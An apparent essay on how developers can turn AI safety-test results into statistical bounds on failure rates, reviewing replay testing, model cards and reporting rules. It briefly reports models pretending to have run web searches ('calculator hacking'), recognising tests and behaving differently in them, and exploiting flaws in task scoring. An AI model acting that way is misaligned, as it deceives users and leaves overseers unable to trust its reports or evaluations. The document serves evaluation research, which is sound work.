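Developers can avoid many of the clues that a model is being tested by using real requests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took random conversations from an earlier model's traffic, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next answer. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 judged the replayed conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

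After release, the researchers compared the forecasts with what happened. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. (The comparison covers only the kinds of harmful content that both methods tested.) But for GPT-5.4, many rates barely changed, and the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

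The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause was a mismatch between the software used for replay and the live product. If the two had matched, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, caused by changes in what users asked.

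The hypothetical developer could replay 2,995 random conversations from last month and, if none failed, claim a failure rate below 0.1% for traffic like last month's. To allow for a 2.5-fold error, it would need about 7,500 conversations. It would also have to check what the logs leave out. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, requests through the API and conversations with attached files. If 1% of the hypothetical model's conversations include attachments and the replay omits them, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure rate is again above 1%. Replay also doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a million replayed ones.

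Replay is harder for agents, because their actions change files, accounts and websites. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so developers simulate those systems' responses. Williams and colleagues had a second model generate the responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past responses. Another model, shown a real run and a simulated one, did no better than chance at identifying the real one. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler method for customer-service agents, in which any tool that would change data returns an invented response. This catches faulty requests to the tools but doesn't test delays, lasting changes or the behaviour of the systems behind the tools.

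OpenAI has also built tests from incidents during internal use of a long-running agent, on the principle that test runs should match real ones in kind and length. It found that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would do better. Public conversations can thus give a rough estimate of a failure rate, but not one precise enough to show whether a rate close to the limit is above or below it.

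### When a harder test gives a cautious bound

When developers deliberately make their tests harder than ordinary use, the real failure rate is often lower than the measured one. For example, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests through the API. If one real request in 100 were harmful in the same way and the model never failed on the others, its overall failure rate would be 0.053%.

A bound from a hard test is conservative for ordinary use if the model fails on real requests no more often, on average, than on the test cases. Under that assumption, the developer's 2,000 prompts without a failure support the 0.15% bound for all traffic, even if every prompt was an attack and almost no user is an attacker. This assumption is also a linking assumption, and it is most plausible when a failure requires a harmful request, such as one for instructions to make a weapon.

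It is much less plausible for failures that arise in ordinary work. Calculator hacking can occur without a harmful request, so a test made up of attacks could miss it. A model can also refuse every openly dangerous request and still tell a patient to take the wrong dose. Even for harmful content, a blunt request may be easier to refuse than the polite, indirect one that a real user would write.

OpenAI's difficult prompts come from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Once a developer has trained a new model to handle such prompts, they may be easier for it than fresh ones. This may partly explain why OpenAI's prompts predicted the direction of change little better than chance.

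Hsu and Arnesen found lower scores in tests, which would make a bound conservative for those models and tasks. But the gap depended on what the models believed the test was about, so a developer cannot assume the same gap for the next model without measuring it again. A hard test of resistance to attackers is conservative only if its prompts are at least as effective as the best ones attackers will find.

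## How developers report uncertainty and what a reader needs

An outsider needs at least the number of cases and the number of failures to turn a developer's test result into a bound on the failure rate. Developers have often left out one or both. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta describe their models, and found only one result for a yes-or-no measure of harm that included exact counts of cases and failures. This was presumably the result for Claude 2, which gave four harmful responses to 328 prompts. None of the nine documents included enough information to correct for related test cases.

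Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents it covers are old. The earliest date from 2023, when OpenAI published its GPT-4 report, and the latest is Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) shows how much practice varied between companies in the same period. For biological and chemical weapons, it rates Anthropic's level of detail as high and Google DeepMind's as moderate. It lists at least ten such evaluations for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek's R1.

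*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a review of documents from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, proposes that an outside reader should be able to follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. A detailed report can still lack the counts a reader needs to check the first of these steps.

### What a reader can work out from the Fable 5.1 card

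Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives more information than the documents Kaur reviewed, though not for every test. The table adds the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which the card omits. These bounds assume that the test cases are independent and that the grading has no errors.

| Test | What Anthropic prints | Cases | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful election requests, API | 99.67% harmless (± 0.66%) | 300 | 1 | 1.57% |
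| Harmful election requests, claude.ai | 100% harmless | 300 | 0 | 0.99% |
| Harmful hacking queries, automated attacker | No useful information | 100 | 0 | 2.95% |
| Dual-use hacking queries, same attacker | Useful information for two | 100 | 2 | 6.2% |
| Code files with a known vulnerability, same attacker | No working exploit | 24 | 0 | 11.7% |
| Conversations about self-harm, claude.ai | 94% appropriate (± 7%) | about 50 | about 3 | about 15% |

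In the first row, the reader has to work out the number of failures. One failure in 300 gives a harmless rate of 99.67%, and the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.65 points, almost exactly the printed figure. The match also suggests that the model answered each prompt once. But adding the printed margin to the score gives an upper limit of 100.33%, which is impossible. The exact two-sided interval for the failure rate is about 0.01% to 1.84%.

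Anthropic bolds the best score in this table and notes that the bolding ignores the margin of error. The note matters because 99.67% and a rival score of 100% differ by only one answer.

The three hacking results come from Gray Swan, an outside testing company whose automated attacker adapts to the model's replies. The card states both counts for these results. Each bound applies to similar queries or files attacked by the same program, and a better attacker could succeed more often. Two of Gray Swan's successes were on dual-use queries, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, so they are less serious than a success on the harmful list would have been.

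The table for self-harm conversations gives no number of cases, but the margin contains a clue. Solving the normal approximation for n gives

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / margin²

On the API, the model behaved appropriately in 60% of these conversations, with a margin of error of 14 points. Under the formula, those figures imply a sample of 47 conversations. Allowing for rounding, a test of 50 conversations would fit both that margin and the one for claude.ai. If the model behaved appropriately in 94% of 50 conversations, it would have behaved badly in three.

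The older Fable 5 scored 100% on claude.ai, so the new model appears worse. But if the two were equally safe and each had 50 conversations, all three failures would still come from the new one about one time in eight. Anthropic reports no margin of error for the 100%, although 50 conversations without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate.

This reconstruction works less well for the main test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages. The printed margins are 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 on the API, 0.08 for the same model on claude.ai and 0.16 for Claude Opus 5 on the API. By the same formula, these would correspond to about 3,600, 28,000 and 53,000 independent answers. Anthropic may have collected far fewer answers for the first figure or calculated its margin differently. In discussing these results, Anthropic doesn't explain the difference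 and refers to the Opus 5 card for most of the method. The comparison with Opus 5 still holds, because the 1.67-point gap is more than twice the wider margin.

Anthropic describes how it built a new test of influence operations, such as running networks of fake citizens online. It wrote 16 scenarios and generated ten conversations from each. For a model that handled all 160 conversations well, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1.9% if the conversations were independent and 17% if every conversation from one scenario went the same way. Readers can calculate this range from the published structure, but they would need to know the correlation within scenarios to choose a figure inside it.

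The bounds also depend on how accurate the graders are. In the test of political even-handedness, a Claude model scores another Claude model's answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. The accompanying text gives no error rate for the grader.

### A threshold without a consequence

Anthropic's test of influence campaigns run by AI agents had a threshold, and a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation scale. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets.

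Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated. If simulated targets make a high score inconclusive, the developer should say so before the test, and say whether a low score would be reassuring. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether any result could have changed the decision.

The same difficulty arises with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz quotes an exercise from their card in which experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks. Of 16 participants in one scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. The exact 95% interval for that share is 54% to 96%, and the real uncertainty is larger because participants worked in teams and probably influenced each other's opinions. The card gives both counts, but Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have crossed the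 threshold, and that question remains open.

### OpenAI's and Google's cards

Six days after releasing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the clean results together with the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognised tests and the limits of monitoring. It also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training, so readers can tell that those tests could not have shaped the training.

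The warning applies to every clean test, so readers also need the counts to judge how much reliability a particular result supports. A clean result on either 500 or 50,000 cases doesn't establish reliability across settings, but for cases like those in the test, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% with 500 cases and 0.006% with 50,000.

In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests taken from real use and from red teaming, and that it makes fewer unnecessary refusals. To check the first part, a reader needs to know how many of the shared prompts each model failed, and how many only one of them failed. To check the second, the reader needs the same counts for harmless requests. An improvement on hard prompts also may not carry over to ordinary traffic, which OpenAI's earlier set of difficult prompts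 predicted poorly.

Google DeepMind divides this information between model cards and safety reports. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to give essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. Google DeepMind says on its website that its model cards summarise separate safety reports, which contain the full evaluation results. The safety report is therefore the better starting point for a reader who wants to calculate a bound. A short card is reasonable if it links each headline result to the counts, because a reader can't calculate a bound from a percentage alone.

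Google DeepMind also estimates expected harm for the most severe risks. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, it calls these estimates "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking, and it uses them to set priorities. Setting priorities requires less precision than deciding whether a failure rate is below a limit.

### What the developers recommend

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) advises that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Most readers would take "safer" to mean much more than that, so cards would be clearer if they stated the narrower claim next to each comparison.

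The guide distinguishes safety tests from capability tests. A safety test measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. It should cover requests made with harmless intentions, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, as well as malicious ones.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, recommends stating exactly what counts as a pass or a fail, and measuring unnecessary refusals along with harm. The Fable 5.1 card gives a refusal rate next to most of its harm rates, and states what counts as a failure in some places. In the influence-operations test, for example, partial help towards a harmful goal counts as a failure even if the model does not complete the request.

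OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators, published in May 2026, focuses on how the test was run. OpenAI recommends that a report include the claim, the exact system tested, the number of attempts and computing time allowed, the methods used to draw out the behaviour, and the checks for anything that could distort the score. If refusals spoiled some results, the report should give the number affected.

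Some of Anthropic's tests meet this standard. In one, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model, can return to an earlier point in the conversation when a safeguard blocks it, and is counted as successful only if a program confirms that the attack worked. Anthropic standardised this test at eight runs per model. It also reports that one outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on its attacks and sent more than 6,500 requests. A reader can compare these figures with the time and number of requests a real attacker might use.

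But a report could follow every recommendation in OpenAI's playbook without stating the number of cases, the number of failures or a confidence interval. The playbook covers what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. It doesn't cover how outsiders should evaluate a model's tendency to misbehave, which is the topic closest to the hypothetical developer's claim that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations end in harm.

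### Duties and advice

According to Anthropic's card, the company's compliance framework is designed to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The two differ in legal force and in what they require of a test.

SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks. It sets no sample size, significance level or statistical power. Because it concerns catastrophes, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people, it would not normally cover a developer's failure rate on forged prescriptions.

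The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories commit to rigorous evaluations. The code's examples of evidence for rigour include large enough samples and measures of statistical significance and power. This comes closest to a statistical requirement, but the code sets no minimum sample size, so each signatory has to derive one from its own limit.

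The signatories send their full model reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The office could therefore have the counts for a test when other readers do not.

NIST's guidance on automated benchmarks recommends that evaluators analyse and report uncertainty, but companies are free to ignore it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, similarly recommends giving enough information for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Neither document would stop a developer from publishing "100%" without the number of test cases.

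### A short reporting form

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for each category of harm. Several fields require numbers that are hard to obtain, such as how often a red-team procedure would succeed against an acceptable model. Covering 16 policy areas would take 352 entries. The shorter version below keeps the fields that a reader needs to calculate a bound or judge whether that bound applies. The last column gives invented details of the hypothetical developer's test.

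| Field | Why a reader needs it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and limit | A developer who picks the limit afterwards can always meet it | Under 0.1% of conversations end in harm; limit set before testing |
| System tested | Safeguards and system prompts change the failure rate | Release version with its own system prompt |
| Source of cases | The bound covers only the population sampled | English prompts by staff, no attachments |
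| Number and structure of cases | Related cases carry less information | 2,000 prompts from 100 templates, one answer each |
| Failure rule and grader | A grader that misses failures makes the model look safer | Any usable harmful instruction; grader caught 40 of 50 planted failures |
| Failures | No bound is possible without the count | 0 |
| Bound and assumptions | The count alone hides how much risk remains | 0.15% for independent cases and a perfect grader; 0.52% after correction |
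| History of the test | Reuse, retries and early stopping make a pass easier | New prompts, one version, size fixed in advance |
| Other results | Metrics chosen afterwards can hide failures | No categories removed |
| Known gaps | A model may behave differently outside the test | Other languages and attackers untested; test recognition not measured |
| Outside check | A reader can see who had access and who could block publication | None |
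| Consequence | A threshold matters only if it can change the decision | Limit not met, no release on this evidence |

The two bounds differ by more than a factor of three, partly because of the templates. The developer estimated a correlation of 0.1 from an older model's failures, and at that correlation the beta-binomial bound is 0.28%.

The grader accounts for the rest. Each of the 50 planted failures came from a different template. With the 5% chance of error split between the grader and the model, the grader's catch rate could be as low as 66%. If the grader misses every failure from the templates it handles badly, the bound rises to 0.52%, or 5,200 harmful conversations a day if real traffic resembles the test.

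The exact formula applies to whole numbers of independent cases, so Kaur recommends that developers publish an exact bound calculated from the actual counts, along with a second bound that models the grouping of cases. A reader who disagrees with the correlation assumed in the second bound can then replace it without guessing what the developer did.

Kaur also suggests stating the strongest claim that a test supports, chosen from a ranked list that gives the number of cases each claim requires. For a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of half that, halving the odds that the model is dangerous takes 1,386 independent cases with no failures. Keeping a dangerous model's chance of passing below 5% takes 2,995. If the developer's 2,000 prompts were independent, they would support the first claim but not the second. Because they come from 100 templates, they are worth only about 1,090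 independent cases and support neither.

Kaur's form has a field where the developer states that a failure is too rare for any practical test to detect and lists the other evidence it relies on.

### Rewriting "the model passed our safety tests"

With the form filled in, the hypothetical developer can replace its original sentence with a statement that a reader can check:

> The safety team ran the release version once on each of 2,000 English prompts that staff wrote from 100 templates. The grader flagged no harmful answers, but it had caught only 40 of 50 planted failures. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the team is 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.52% of requests like these. The release limit is 0.1%, so this test does not justify release. It also gives no bound on the failure rate for other languages, conversations with attachments or determined attackers.

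The original sentence describes the same 2,000 answers as the new one, but makes the model seem ready for release. The new sentence shows why the developer should wait and what to improve first. A better-tested grader could lower the bound towards 0.28% without any new prompts, but getting it below 0.1% would require more templates.

The statement would be just as useful if the result supported release. A reader could then check whether the limit was sensible and whether the prompts and system prompt resembled their own use.

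### Secrecy, false precision and judgement

Developers have a reason to withhold some details. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It has removed some information from its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

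Most of the information on the form would be of little use to an attacker, such as the fact that the developer ran 2,000 prompts from 100 templates or that the grader missed ten planted failures. A breakdown of failures by language or type of attack would help an attacker more, because it shows what to try first. The developer could publish the totals and show the breakdown only to outside evaluators, who would then publish their conclusions.

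The value of this arrangement depends on the evaluators' freedom to publish. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, the company had the right to redact or veto the review. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change, and they expect different terms in future. Even an unused veto matters to a reader who sees only published reviews. If a company blocked every critical review, that reader would see only favourable ones, however unsafe the model was. The form therefore records who could block publication.

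Another worry is that an interval makes a rough test look exact. A reader may take "94.67% ± 0.73%" to mean that the answer is known to within a point, but the margin doesn't account for biased grading or unrealistic prompts. OpenAI gives an example from METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which measured the length of tasks the model could complete. The first estimate, about 13 hours, counted successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring, a problem that a narrower margin of error would not have revealed. After human reviewers discounted those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

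This is a good argument against publishing an interval alone, but not for leaving the interval out, since "100%" without a margin looks even more exact. It is better to state the assumptions next to the bound and, when the scoring rule is open to dispute, to give the result under each reasonable rule. In METR's case, a reader learns far more from both figures together than from either one with a margin.

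Some release decisions also rest on judgements that no number of test cases can replace. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the actual training process and the alignment assessment. Each claim on its own is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

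Four moderately strong arguments can combine into a very strong one only if they can fail independently. If a model can hide its aims from every method Anthropic uses, the four arguments may fail together, much as 20 variants of one template do. So even without a failure count, a reader needs to know how the pieces of evidence are related.

Mowshowitz describes the decisions on Anthropic's main risk categories more bluntly: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but doubts it would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A developer that relies on judgement can still commit in advance to what would change its mind. In the biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, no expert report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Before the next exercise, Anthropic could publish the score at which it would treat the threshold as crossed.
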